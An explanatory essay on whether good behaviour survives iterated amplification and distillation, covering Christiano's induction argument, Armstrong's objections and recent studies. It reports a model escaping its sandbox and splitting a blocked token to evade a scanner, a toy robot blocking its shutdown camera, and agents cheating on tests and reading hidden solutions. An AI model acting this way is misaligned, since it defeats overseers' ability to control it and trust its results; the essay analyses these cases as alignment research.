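# Do Good Properties Survive Amplification and Distillation? The Objections and the Replies

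## How amplification and distillation are meant to preserve good behaviour

Iterated amplification and distillation, usually shortened to IDA, is a proposal for training artificial intelligence (AI) systems that become more capable than the people who teach them, without losing the good behaviour they began with. Paul Christiano, a researcher who worked on the idea at OpenAI, set it out in a series of blog posts from 2016 onwards. The procedure alternates between two steps. In amplification, a person answers a hard question with the help of many copies of the current model. In distillation, developers train a new model to reproduce that answer on its own. Copies of the new model then replace the old ones, and the two steps repeat.

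The proposal responds to a trade-off between safety and ability in machine learning. Developers can train a model to imitate a competent person, which keeps it more or less within the range of things people do and so limits both its danger and its ability. Or they can use reinforcement learning, where the model tries things out and receives a reward for good results. It can then find strategies no person would have thought of, but somebody has to supply the reward, and a slightly wrong reward can lead to very bad results once a capable system pursues it hard enough. Christiano hoped to reach superhuman ability through a long chain of steps, each about as safe as imitation.

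### The scheme and its notation

Call the person H, for the overseer. Call the model after n rounds A[n]. Amplify(H, A[n]) is the team that consists of H and many copies of A[n], together with whatever notes and tools they share. Distil is a training procedure that takes a slow system and produces a single fast model that behaves like it. One round is then

A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n])).

The first model, A[0], comes from distilling H alone. The recursion does not require A[0] to be nearly as capable as H, though some accounts assume it is. The process could start from an untrained network. H would ignore the useless helpers and work alone, so the first distillation would be plain imitation of H. H stays the same person throughout, and only the quality of the help changes from round to round.

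Suppose a town council asks whether to build a second bridge, and H can spend 15 minutes on any question. The developers have trained A[0] on many of H's 15-minute answers to all sorts of questions. If the council asks A[0], it gets roughly the answer H could have given in that time, perhaps a few sensible remarks about traffic and cost.

In the first round, H splits the bridge question into five smaller ones for copies of A[0] to answer. How many vehicles cross now, and how much time do they lose? What would the bridge cost to build and maintain? Who would lose land or live with more noise? What else could the town do with the money? How fast will the far bank grow? Each copy answers one question. H reads the answers, notices that the traffic estimate is based on four lanes and the cost estimate on two, sends the cost question back with the number of lanes fixed, and writes a recommendation.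 The team does the same for thousands of other questions, and the developers train A[1] on the pairs of questions and final answers. A[1] has to go from the question to the recommendation in one step, without consulting anyone.

In the second round H faces the bridge question again, now with copies of A[1]. H still spends a quarter of an hour reading, splitting and combining, but each of the five smaller questions now goes to a model that answers it about as well as a whole team did one round earlier. The cost answer now covers foundations, steel, interest and repairs separately, because the team that A[1] imitates would have split the question that way. H can therefore spend the quarter-hour on how the parts affect one another. The developers then train A[2] to reproduce this better recommendation, again in one step.

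The rounds are meant to give a model the benefit of far more human thought than anyone has to carry out. If distillation were perfect and H always asked five questions, A[1] would stand for the work of 1 + 5 = 6 people, A[2] for 1 + 5 + 25 = 31, and A[n] for (5ⁿ⁺¹ − 1)/4. At n = 10 that is more than twelve million quarter-hours of human thought, but each question never takes more than one H and five model calls. Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, treat this as the key property of the method. Fully splitting a problem can take a number of calls that grows exponentially with the problem's size, and training in rounds avoids building the full tree.

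The Distil step can train the new model to copy the team's answers, or it can reward the model according to how highly the team rates the model's answers. Christiano prefers using rewards. Some readers who accept that copying is safe are much less sure about rewards, because a model trained to get high ratings can produce answers no team would have written.

### HCH, the tree without end

If every distillation is perfect and the number of rounds grows without limit, the recursion approaches an ideal that Christiano calls HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a man named Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had that same machine. Hugh is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who consults further copies, and so on. Christiano proposed this in January 2016 as the most precise specification he had of a person's enlightened judgement, though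 he granted that it had plenty of problems.

The tree works, and eventually stops, if each Hugh answers what he can and passes on only questions that are smaller than the one he received. For example, a Hugh who wants to prove a conjecture may see that it would follow from three lemmas. He sends each lemma to a copy, and a copy who gets stuck breaks its lemma into smaller ones and passes those on. If every Hugh instead handed on his question unchanged, nobody would do any work, and many answers would be consistent with the definition. These could in principle include a message so persuasive that every Hugh who reads it passes it on.

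Nobody can build HCH, but it serves as a target and helps separate two worries about the scheme. One is that a tree of careful people would itself give harmful or foolish answers, which better training would not fix. The other is that the models developers can actually train would differ from the tree, even if the tree would give good answers. Whether such a tree would be very capable depends on factored cognition, the hypothesis that people can split hard thinking into small pieces, each of which someone can do while seeing little of the whole.

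### The comparison with AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind published in 2017, learns in this pattern. It is the scheme's standard illustration but not its origin, since Christiano had described HCH almost two years earlier. In his October 2017 post *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, he called the program a proof of concept.

The program learns two functions of the board. The function p predicts which move the program will end up choosing, and v predicts who will win. To choose a move, the program runs 1,600 steps of Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible moves and replies. The program uses p to steer the search towards promising lines and v to help judge them. The search picks better moves than p would alone, so it serves as Amplify. Training then adjusts p to predict the search's chosen move directly, which is Distil. A better p improves the search,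 which then provides a better target to train p on. The process would stop only at a fixed point, where searching no longer changed p's predictions.

For real-world goals, Christiano wanted to replace this kind of search with something closer to a well-meaning person thinking for longer, which H and the copies are meant to provide. He thought the search would fail to preserve alignment because it optimises as strongly as possible for whatever simple goal the programmer supplied.

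The replacement removes an independent check. Every game of Go ends with a winner, even if both sides play at random, so the program's judgements are repeatedly tested against a result that does not depend on them. The bridge question has no such result, at least not on the day H writes the recommendation. H and the helpers must judge whether an answer is good, and the helpers learned their judgement from earlier teams. If the team makes a mistake consistently, the next model will learn it as if it were correct. In the discussion under his post, Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general, and more likely to be stable.

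### Trials on small problems

Where correct answers exist, people can test the recursion. Evans and colleagues sort tasks into levels of increasing difficulty, T₀, T₁, T₂, and so on. People supply solutions only for T₀, but they also demonstrate how to break a task at one level into tasks at the level below. The model learns from both, so it can take H's place in splitting tasks and combining the results. To multiply 384 by 19, for example, it would add 300 × 19 and 84 × 19, splitting those products further until only single-digit multiplications and multiplications by ten were left. It then trains on its own answers to the T₁ tasks until it can solve them without splitting, and repeats the process for T₂ and each higher level.

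Christiano and colleagues had run an experiment of this kind in 2018. One of their tasks was to find the shortest path between two points s and t in a network, which has a natural recursion:

min-dist(s, t) = the smallest value of min-dist(s, x) + dist(x, t), over all points x adjacent to t.

The experiment used a slightly more complicated version. It compared two ways of training a Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. One copy received solved examples of only the smallest problems and learned to solve larger ones through amplification and distillation. The other received solved examples of problems of every size. The first copy performed nearly as well as the second.

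The experiment shows that ability can grow through repeated amplification and distillation, at least when someone already knows the right way to split the problem. It gives little evidence about motives, because finding the shortest path has a clear right answer and left the model no room to pursue a different goal. Evans and colleagues also point out that a small network cannot learn to multiply large integers in a single step even from correct answers, let alone from its own. They add that, in general, no single call to a model can reproduce what an exponentially large tree of calls computes.

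A more ambitious current plan follows the same pattern: AI agents would do alignment research and assess the next generation of agents. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that this could produce catastrophically misleading assurances of safety, even if the agents are not trying to sabotage the work.

### The argument by induction

None of this yet gives a reason to trust A[50]. Nobody can check A[50] directly, since by assumption it outperforms anyone who might do the checking. The case for trusting it runs through all the models before it:

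1. The first model, A[0], behaves well.
2. If A[n] behaves well, so does the team Amplify(H, A[n]).
3. If the team behaves well, so does the model A[n+1] that developers distil from it.
4. Enough rounds lead to a highly capable model.

The first three premises have the form of a proof by mathematical induction, with a base case and a step from each model to the next. If they hold, every model in the sequence behaves well, however long the sequence. The fourth premise makes this conclusion useful.

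Proponents argue that A[0] only does what H would do, and that H can check its work. In the team, they say, each copy still acts as an assistant of H would, on work that H has assigned, and H decides what to do with the results. Eliezer Yudkowsky disputed this premise in comments that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published, arguing that a system made of aligned parts need not be aligned. Stuart Armstrong's objection applies to the whole progression from small tasks to large ones, since a model may behave well only because its tasks and its power are limited.

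Two things are meant to preserve good behaviour during distillation. First, sufficiently narrow training should introduce no behaviour that the team did not show. Second, the supervisor is always stronger than its student. A[n+1] should be more capable than A[n] but less capable than the team that trains it, so the team can examine its work and catch a harmful plan. *Paul’s research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, compares this to a tax audit, in which the team carries out thorough checks only occasionally, because they take a lot of resources, and severely penalises anything subversive it finds. The FAQ also warns against picturing the scheme as repeated imitation. It attributes most of the assurance to these inspections and to training that makes the model robust to strange inputs.

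For capability to keep growing, a team of copies of a model must gain more over the single model than distillation then loses, round after round. There must also be no class of problem that such a team can never solve, however long it works.

Ajeya Cotra's 2018 exposition, which the FAQ recommends as an introduction, divides the burden a little differently. She gives three assumptions:

- Distillation robustly preserves alignment. Narrow and safe techniques can produce a much faster agent that acts as the overseer would have acted, with no misaligned optimisation added and nothing important in the overseer's values lost.
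- Amplification robustly preserves alignment. There is some way of calling an aligned agent many times over that reliably avoids introducing misaligned optimisation.
- At least some human experts can use amplification again and again to reach arbitrarily high capability. This in turn requires a threshold of general ability above which a person with enough time, memory and similarly able assistants can eventually solve anything that an arbitrarily intelligent system could solve, and it requires that some people are above the threshold.

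Cotra thought these conditions were probably necessary but probably not sufficient. She also acknowledged that Amplify and Distil were placeholders for procedures nobody yet knew how to specify. She did not list the good behaviour of A[0] as a condition, and treated it as following, more or less, from imitating a person by narrow methods.

### What "behaves well" could mean

An argument by induction needs one precise property, the invariant, that is true at the start and remains true after each step. "Behaves well" is too vague to be the invariant, and the literature contains at least four candidate replacements.

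A system is aligned, in Christiano's sense, if it is trying to do what its operator wants. A corrigible system tries to help its operator and to keep the operator informed, in control and able to correct it. A reliable system rarely fails on the questions it usually receives. A system is secure if even a determined searcher would struggle to find an input that makes it misbehave.

The first of these is weaker than it sounds. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, an April 2018 post, Christiano describes an assistant who buys apples for H, believing that H likes them, when H in fact prefers oranges. The assistant is aligned, because alignment concerns motives, not knowledge or skill. Christiano lists building an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one among the mistakes an aligned assistant could still make. This matters for the induction because A[n]'s job is to help build the next AI,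 and a round could go wrong even if A[n] has good intentions.

This is one reason the invariant Christiano had in mind is closer to corrigibility. The FAQ describes a corrigible model as one that is aligned and also extremely cautious about whether it is aligned enough and cautious enough. Such a model would check with its overseer when in doubt, which might keep small misunderstandings from growing from round to round. Corrigibility also depends on reliability and security, since a model that one odd input can derail does not stay corrigible. Christiano proposed a separate procedure for each. Reliability amplification combines copies that are right, say, 80 per cent of the time into a team that is right far more often. Security amplification combines copies so that inputs that derail the team are harder to find than inputs that derail a single copy.

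### The prize of 2018

Christiano did not claim that the premises were established. In 2017 he put the chance that the basic strategy could eventually train benign versions of one leading kind of reinforcement learner at "perhaps as high as 50%", as quoted by a reader in the discussion under *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*. In March 2018, in *Prize for probable problems*, he offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed.

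He already knew of many possible problems, so he wanted arguments showing that all the natural ways of fixing a problem fail. He doubted that a mathematical proof would settle much, because the question can be formalised in so many ways. When a reader asked which arguments had changed his mind, he named several, including one that had forced him to lower his goals for security amplification. He said that none of them used heavy mathematical machinery.

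The post also lists the failures that he himself thought might kill the approach:

- Some important parts of thinking may be too large to learn safely from a human and yet impossible to break up safely. Security amplification might be impossible for a related reason.
- A closer look at what amplification has to do may show that it does not get around the basic problems that MIRI works on, and that it needs a much deeper understanding of how effective thinking works.
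- Amplification may magnify certain errors, or certain kinds of malign optimisation, that nobody can easily control or study in advance.
- Corrigibility may be incoherent, or too hard to learn, or less forgiving of prediction errors than he was counting on, or amplification may fail to preserve it.
- It may be impossible to guarantee properties such as corrigibility in the worst case.
- Informed oversight, in which the overseer judges an action with access to what the model knew when it chose that action, may be impossible even if amplification works well.

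Three of the six concern amplification directly, and a fourth does so in part. Distillation comes in mainly through the demand for worst-case guarantees.

Christiano awarded $5,000 to Wei Dai for a post, and the discussion around it, on the difficulty of learning corrigibility in small pieces. Eric Langlois received $3,000 for one point in a comment, an intuitive reason to expect security amplification to be harder than it looks. The remaining $2,000 went to William Saunders for a post that explained a constraint on the design clearly enough, in Christiano's view, to make people less optimistic about the scheme.

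## Good behaviour that depends on limited tasks and limited power

In March 2018, Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, published a critique titled *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*. He objected to the idea that a round could "preserve alignment", but not really to distillation, since he thought experiments would decide whether it works. He argued that almost any system people call aligned is aligned only in certain circumstances and up to a certain level of power. Anyone who claims that alignment survives a round therefore has to specify the circumstances and the level of power, and a claim limited in this way is much weaker than the inductive argument needs.

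Armstrong's simplest example is a spam filter. The filter serves its users well as long as it can only sort the messages that reach it. If it could also influence who sends and receives messages, the same goal of keeping spam low might lead it to stop strangers from writing at all. An oracle, a system that only answers questions, is likewise aligned as long as it stays contained. Armstrong thought that even people are not unconditionally aligned with themselves, because in many circumstances others can get them to act against their own interests. The one exception he allowed was "friendly AI", a hypothetical system that would act in people's interests in almost all circumstances and at every level of power.

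Armstrong writes T[n] for the tasks that A[n] will attempt and P[n] for the policies it can choose among, which stand in for its power. Let Good(A, T, P) mean that model A behaves well on tasks T when it can choose any policy in P. Two claims about a round are then easy to confuse:

Good(A[n], T[n], P[n]) ⇒ Good(A[n+1], T[n], P[n])

Good(A[n], T[n], P[n]) ⇒ Good(A[n+1], T[n+1], P[n+1])

In the upper line, the new model handles the old tasks, with the old options, as well as its predecessor did. Armstrong agreed that people could probably design a round with that property. But the induction needs the lower line, because each round is meant to produce a model that does more and has more ways of doing it. If a model gives the town council good advice on the bridge when all it can do is write a paragraph, that doesn't show how it would behave with the authority to sign contracts.

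### The box-moving robot

Armstrong's critique also mentions a box-moving agent that is aligned only while it cannot look more than 16 moves ahead. The agent comes from his earlier post *A toy model of the control problem*. He wrote that post after Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds AI safety research, suggested a model that people could analyse without loaded words such as "autonomy" and "consciousness".

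A robot moves around a grid that contains six boxes and a hole. Its designers want exactly one box in the hole. They give the robot a reward of 1 if a box is in the hole at the end, and subtract a tiny penalty for each step. They have programmed it for a noisy environment, in which each box in the hole earns the reward with probability 0.99. With k boxes in the hole, the expected reward before penalties is 1 − 0.01ᵏ, which is 0.99 for one box, 0.9999 for two and 0.999999999999 for six. If the step penalty is small enough, the robot therefore does best by pushing in all six. As a safeguard, the designers install a camera that looks along the bottom row into the hole and switches the robot off as soon as a box appears there.

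Armstrong later programmed a simplified version, which he described in *Toy model of the AI control problem*, and worked out what the robot does at each depth of planning.

| Moves the robot looks ahead | What it does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Moves at random |
| 3 | Crashes itself quickly, to limit its losses |
| 6 | Pushes one box into the hole, and the camera switches it off |
| 17 | Pushes a box in front of the camera, then two boxes into the hole |
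| 20 | Blocks the camera and pushes every box into the hole, with no wasted moves |

A tester who watched the robot plan anywhere from 6 to 16 moves ahead would see the behaviour the designers wanted. The reward is the same whatever the planning depth and was wrong from the start, but the mistake doesn't affect the robot's behaviour until it plans further ahead. If training started at 6 moves and each round added one, the first eleven models would pass the test and the twelfth would block the camera.

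Limits on power can also be looser than they appear. In another version of the toy example, the planner cannot move and only tells a very simple pusher which box to aim for. The planner can still leave one box in front of the camera by changing the target halfway through a push, and then proceed as before.

The example has a weakness as an objection to Christiano, who defines alignment by motive. The robot never tried to do what its designers wanted, so by his definition it was already misaligned at depth 6. The example therefore does not show a well-meaning assistant going bad as it gains power. It does show that someone who checks only behaviour at low power cannot tell a well-meaning assistant from this robot. Christiano's stronger definition of alignment, which also covers how a model evaluates its successors, is partly a response to this problem.

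The failure also doesn't require any cunning. A commenter on Armstrong's later writing about the scheme imagined an AI that is careless about energy and uses ten times as much after every round, starting from one watt. After ten rounds it draws 10 gigawatts, about the output of ten large power stations. After nineteen it would need 10 billion gigawatts, more than fifty times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Each model is exactly as careless as the one before, so a check that compares A[n+1] with A[n] finds no change. People would notice the energy use long before round nineteen, but the same kind of growth is more worrying in side effects that nobody has thought to measure.

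### Tasks that are right only in context

Armstrong also doubted that a copy inside the team could know whether its own small task was good. Seizing someone is usually wrong, but it is right if the person has escaped from prison. Surgeons cut people open, film-makers manipulate their audiences' emotions, and telling the truth can violate someone's privacy. Whether an AI should kill a pigeon depends on whether it is one of too many common pigeons in a city or the last male passenger pigeon. Even a harmless errand, such as driving a virtuous person to an important meeting, requires deciding which pigeons the car may run over on the way.

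Suppose a copy working on the bridge is asked to list the landowners along the river and what each owes the bank. The request would be the same whether the list was meant to help H work out fair compensation or to show which owners are desperate enough to sell cheaply.

Armstrong considered two remedies. H could give every copy the full context, but this would remove part of the scheme's appeal, which was that each copy could be safe in its own role while only the top of the tree had the full context. Or H could write a specification that settles in advance every trade-off the copy might face. He thought this would be as hard as building friendly AI outright for any complicated task.

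A copy could also ask what the list is for. A corrigible assistant would be inclined to do so, and Wei Dai pointed out under Armstrong's post that Cotra's exposition, Armstrong's main source, did not mention corrigibility. Asking helps only if the copy recognises which missing fact matters, and every question takes up some of H's quarter-hour. A reader working with Ought, an organisation that ran experiments on factored cognition, suggested that small tasks might isolate the moral questions, so that people could test and study those especially thoroughly. That seems plausible for questions that look moral, but a list of debts looks like bookkeeping and might not get that scrutiny.

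### Extreme situations

A commenter under *Prize for probable problems* raised the related objection that whether a powerful AI is aligned depends heavily on what it does in extreme situations, since the arrival of such an AI is itself one. Developers cannot easily test for those situations early on, so the first round might lose alignment in extreme cases and keep it in all the ordinary ones without anyone knowing. For instance, a model that does what H wants and a model that does whatever H will approve of may give identical advice about bridges. They behave differently only when they can change what H approves of.

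Another reader thought part of this could be tested with AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero. An experimenter could weaken the game's independent check on who has won, for example by letting the program choose which part of the board the check covers, and see whether training still stabilises.

Christiano granted that a model would perform worse in unusual situations, because it learns rules of thumb that suit the situations in its training. He cared more about whether it would stay corrigible. He said this requires corrigibility to make sense and be easy enough to learn, which he thought probable but far from certain. It also requires techniques that prevent catastrophic failures on inputs unlike the training data. He suspected that such techniques exist, but he was even less confident of this.

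### The reply that nothing has to extrapolate

Christiano's broader reply is that these objections describe a different scheme, in which someone trains a model to be corrigible in one situation and relies on that generalising to another. He first said he did not care how well such generalisation works. He later called that wording much too strong and explained that his approach does not depend on such generalisation.

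In his scheme, developers train A[n+1] directly on the tasks T[n+1], with the options P[n+1] that it will have, and the stronger team examines its work at that level. A[n]'s good record on T[n] is a reason to trust A[n] to help examine that work. Developers don't have to infer from that record how A[n+1] will behave.

The toy robot shows the benefit of a more capable overseer. The camera sees one row of squares and follows one rule, and a robot that looks 17 moves ahead can defeat it. A controller that looked 30 moves ahead would work out why a box was heading for the camera's line of sight. Armstrong considered a similar controller in his original post, one that could simulate the robot and act first. He noted that this stops working once the robot can simulate the controller in return, because two programs that each try to predict the other will not, in general, reach an answer. Keeping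 the overseer well ahead of the student is one way to prevent the student from simulating it.

So the reply closes the gap between Armstrong's two lines, provided that developers can give the model the new tasks during training and the team can judge the results. Judging work on T[n+1] is a new job for the team. If H can split that job into pieces that all lie within T[n], no copy has to work outside the range where it has a good record, although a familiar piece may serve an unfamiliar purpose, as with the list of debts. There are separate disputes about whether a stronger team can judge its student and whether the copies might mislead H in the process.

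Developers must also extrapolate somewhat from a model's behaviour in training to its behaviour in use. They can describe or simulate a chance to escape all human control, but they cannot safely offer the model a real one. Christiano's second condition, about inputs unlike the training data, concerns this problem, and he was less sure of it than of the first.

Armstrong was much friendlier to a more modest version. He said he would be writing a very different post if proponents meant to stop at, say, A[10], keep it safe with methods that need not work at higher levels, and use it to solve the remaining problems of alignment. That plan accepts that the system is aligned only under certain conditions and tries to stay within them. The reader from Ought said that using the system to help people understand safety was one of the main ideas there.

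### What longer tasks do to behaviour

Experiments on current AI systems can test Armstrong's premise. Researchers give an existing model longer or harder tasks and record what it does. These experiments provide much less evidence about Christiano's reply, because they test generalisation and not a full round of amplification and distillation, in which a stronger team trains a successor.

The closest thing to a test of both comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes one of the company's own general-purpose models, built to work alone for very long periods. The model had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, it behaved in ways that the existing pre-deployment tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access.

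In one case the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post the results only on Slack, the company's internal chat, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub, a public site for code. It spent an hour finding a hole in the sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it from posting outside, and then made the submission. Earlier models had given up at the same barrier. They stayed inside at least partly because they were less persistent, which is very close to Armstrong's description of the spam filter.

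In another case, a scanner detected an authentication token, a kind of password, and blocked the model. The model split the token into two disguised fragments and put them back together while the program ran. OpenAI concluded that each step in a long run can look acceptable even though nobody would approve the outcome.

OpenAI then did roughly what Christiano's reply recommends. It turned the incidents into new tests and made them closer in length to real use. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, trained them to remember better, and reports that the resulting model stayed aligned for longer. It also added a monitor that reads the whole run and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. This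 is encouraging for the idea of training and checking at the new level, though OpenAI gives no failure rates and was assessing its own work. It is less encouraging that people discovered the failures by watching the model in use, after it had passed the tests, because the scheme needs an overseer who finds them during training.

Other studies measured the effect of longer exchanges. In *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a simulated user tries to draw an AI agent into unsafe actions. When the exchange could run to its full length instead of stopping after one turn, the unsafe rate rose from 5 to 22 per cent for GPT-4o, from 12 to 41 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 18 to 58 per cent for Mistral Large 3. Stronger models showed the same trend at lower rates. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) ran the same 180 scenarios with limits of four and ten turns. The clearest increase, from 62.9 to 80.0 per cent, was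 in a category for instability over long runs.

The rise in these figures does not by itself show that an agent's conduct deteriorates during a long task, though a short test does understate the risk of a long one. An agent with a fixed 5 per cent chance of misbehaving on each turn would misbehave at least once in 23 per cent of five-turn exchanges. Likewise, a fixed chance per turn that produced a rate of 62.9 per cent over four turns would produce about 92 per cent over ten, more than *ForesightSafety-SAGE* observed. Some of the increase in *BLINDSPOT* also comes from the simulated user, who learns from the agent's answers. When the user could not see those answers, GPT-4o's rate was 11 per cent instead of 22, and Claude Opus 4.6's was 1 per cent instead of 4.

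There is evidence that the length of an agent's input itself changes its conduct. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) varied the amount, type and placement of the text given to an agent and measured how often it refused harmful requests. At 200,000 tokens (fragments of words), GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5 to about 40 per cent, while Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80 to about 10 per cent. Both are older models now, but no one could have predicted from short inputs alone whether each model's refusal rate would rise or fall.

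One likely mechanism is that agents on long runs compress earlier text to save space. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of such agents, describes how this can silently remove a safety rule that the agent received at the start. The compression keeps what helps with the task, and the rule seems irrelevant until the agent breaks it. This fits OpenAI's finding about forgotten instructions.

How a study measures task length also matters. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty, so errors may cause a long run rather than result from it. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by classifying 30 programming tasks by the size of a finished reference solution, from about 1,500 lines of code for a small parser to 110,000 for an operating system. The agents could see tests of each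 separate feature but could not see other tests that combined those features, as real use would.

Nearly every agent passed nearly all the visible tests. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. Zhao and colleagues call this gap reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure while missing its purpose. The term clearly fits some runs, such as one in which the agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. But an agent that honestly tries and fails to make the parts fit together also produces a gap, and more capable models had smaller gaps. Size also explained only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

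### Harder tasks

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to varying T while holding P fixed. The researchers gave five models three puzzles, including Wordle and the Tower of Hanoi, at five levels of difficulty. Each puzzle came with a mock file system containing a hidden solution and an exploitable bug, planted so that software could detect every use of them. These opportunities to cheat were the same at every level. A model that can solve a puzzle honestly has little use for a hidden solution, and for most models and puzzles the share of runs with cheating rose steadily with difficulty, although each combination had only ten runs.

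Roth and colleagues also let three models play ten games of Wordle in a row with full memory of earlier games. The models often cheated for the first time only after several games, and then almost always cheated again. A test of one game would have missed much of this behaviour. Good conduct on one kind of temptation also did not predict good conduct on another. Across the wider benchmark, GPT-5.4 never read a hidden solution but exploited a planted bug in 28 per cent of runs.

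Harder tasks do not always lead to more cheating. *Countdown-Code* (2026) measured cheating by small Qwen models on two sets of programming problems and found less of it on the harder set, where the highest rate was 14 per cent. It suggests that harder problems also make cheating harder. If so, this good behaviour depends on the models' limited ability and would not survive in a more capable model. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that Anthropic's reasoning models cheated less as they became more capable, but could not rule out that the cheating had moved to harder tasks. Newer models do not reliably cheat less. When METR (2026), an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested on the same set-up. Its estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how it treated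 those attempts.

Armstrong's robot fails in a consistent way, by pursuing the wrong goal competently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether the failures of real models look like that. They sampled many answers to the same question and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the tendency to go wrong the same way every time, and variance is inconsistency between attempts. The longer models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This held even between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate. The result is mildly good news for amplification, because combining several attempts reduces variance, as the researchers confirmed. But it describes the kind of error models make, not how often they misbehave, and a model that spends an hour looking for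 a way out of a sandbox does not look like it is making random errors.

Ability may carry over from easy tasks to hard ones better than conduct does. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), nearly every method of training on small graph problems also improved results on larger ones. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025), however, found only limited transfer in either direction, where earlier studies had found a good deal. Transfer of ability does not answer Armstrong's argument, because his robot became dangerous when its planning improved while its goal stayed the same.

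All these studies had some way to score the result. Zhao and colleagues had hidden tests, and Roth and colleagues had planted files. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* notes that nobody can directly measure generalisation to a task if they cannot evaluate performance on it. The developers would have no answer key for A[50]'s tasks.

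## Strengthening the property until it carries over

Armstrong's objection shows that a property can hold for A[n] and still give no assurance about A[n+1]. Mathematicians often have the same problem when they try to prove by induction a statement that is true in every case. They usually solve it by proving a stronger statement, which can be easier because they can then assume more at each step, and Christiano answers Armstrong in the same way.

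A standard example is the sum

S(n) = 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n².

The sum S(n) = 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/n² stays below 2 however many terms one adds, but induction on "S(n) is below 2" fails. The base case holds, since S(1) = 1. For the step, suppose we know only that S(9) is below 2. Then S(9) could be 1.995, and adding the next term, 1/100, would give 2.005. S(9) is really about 1.54, but the assumption doesn't include that.

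Induction does prove the stronger statement S(n) ≤ 2 − 1/n. For n = 1 it reads 1 ≤ 1. If it holds for n, then

S(n+1) ≤ 2 − 1/n + 1/(n+1)² ≤ 2 − 1/n + 1/(n(n+1)) = 2 − 1/(n+1),

which is the same statement for n+1. The stronger statement keeps 1/n in reserve, and that is enough to cover every term still to come. Strength alone would not have helped. "S(n) is at most 1.7" is also true for every n and also stronger than "below 2", but it fails at the inductive step because it keeps nothing in reserve.

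Strengthening the property makes the starting case harder to satisfy. At n = 1, the quantity is 1, which is a full unit below 2 but exactly equal to the stronger bound of 2 − 1/n.

### Christiano's stronger property

In September 2018, after a discussion with Christiano, Armstrong reported how Christiano defined alignment in the inductive argument. An aligned model takes no unaligned actions, and it assesses the decisions of the next, more capable model in a way that preserves alignment, preserves the preservation of alignment, and so on without end. Armstrong agreed that this property carries over from model to model, but he found it far less intuitive than the idea that a nice model can check whether the next one is nice.

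We can split the "and so on" into levels. A model has level 0 if it takes no unaligned actions, level 1 if it also approves only successors with level 0, level 2 if it also approves only successors with level 1, and so on. Each round uses up one level. If A[0] has level 50, then A[50] has level 0, so it behaves well, but we have no reason to trust its approval of A[51]. Christiano's property is all the levels at once. A model that has it approves only successors that also have all the levels, so the property, like the reserve of 1/n, never runs out.

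With this definition, the inductive step is nearly automatic, provided that developers use only successors that pass the assessment. The difficulty is now in the base case, where somebody has to establish that A[0], which imitates a quarter-hour of human work, would help approve only models that approve only good models, and so on up to systems far more capable than any that exist. Armstrong doubted that people could ensure this. One of his readers counted H as A[−1] and H's parents as A[−2], and concluded that the induction has no valid start.

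The stronger property requires skill as well as good motives. Another reader doubted that A[n] could assess A[n+1] well enough. The judge is the whole team, not A[n] alone, but the team's skill at judging still has to keep up with every new model.

In a separate exchange, Christiano described how developers might build that skill as they go. A reader had argued that a team could perform well on average and have no harmful aims, yet still miss an obscure fault in the model it was training. The reader therefore thought the induction needed an extra guarantee that the team can detect such faults in its successors, including the fault of lacking this ability.

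Christiano replied that finding faults is a task like any other. Developers would repeatedly ask the team to find an input on which the current model behaves malignly. This would make up about half of the team's work, so a team that kept failing at it could not be performing well on average. On this account, nobody has to certify every level in advance, because each round trains and tests the skill the next round needs. He conceded that the literal request would not work and that finding a version that does was an important research goal. He thought the approach would fail anyway if no such version exists.

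### Armstrong's four outcomes

Armstrong expected that any property people tried to preserve in this way would meet one of four fates:

- It doesn't carry over.
- It carries over, but only because it already contains everything people want from a friendly AI, so the induction adds nothing.
- It carries over and the induction does real work, but the property is too narrow to make a powerful system safe.
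- It carries over, the induction does real work and the result is safe, but developers need only a step or two.

He thought the last was the least likely.

Good behaviour within limits doesn't carry over, as the box-moving robot shows. At the other extreme, suppose A[0]'s goals already matched exactly what the townspeople would want on reflection, on every question and at any level of power. It would choose successors with the same goals. The rounds would still add ability, since a model with perfect goals but only a quarter-hour's worth of thought could not get far in planning a bridge. Armstrong therefore slightly overstates the point when he comments that the induction then does nothing. The main problem is that nobody knows how to build such an A[0], and the scheme was supposed to make building one unnecessary.

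Narrow properties that carry over are easy to find, such as "gives a source for every figure in its answer." A team can check this property in a model of almost any ability, but a model can have it and still recommend a disastrous bridge project.

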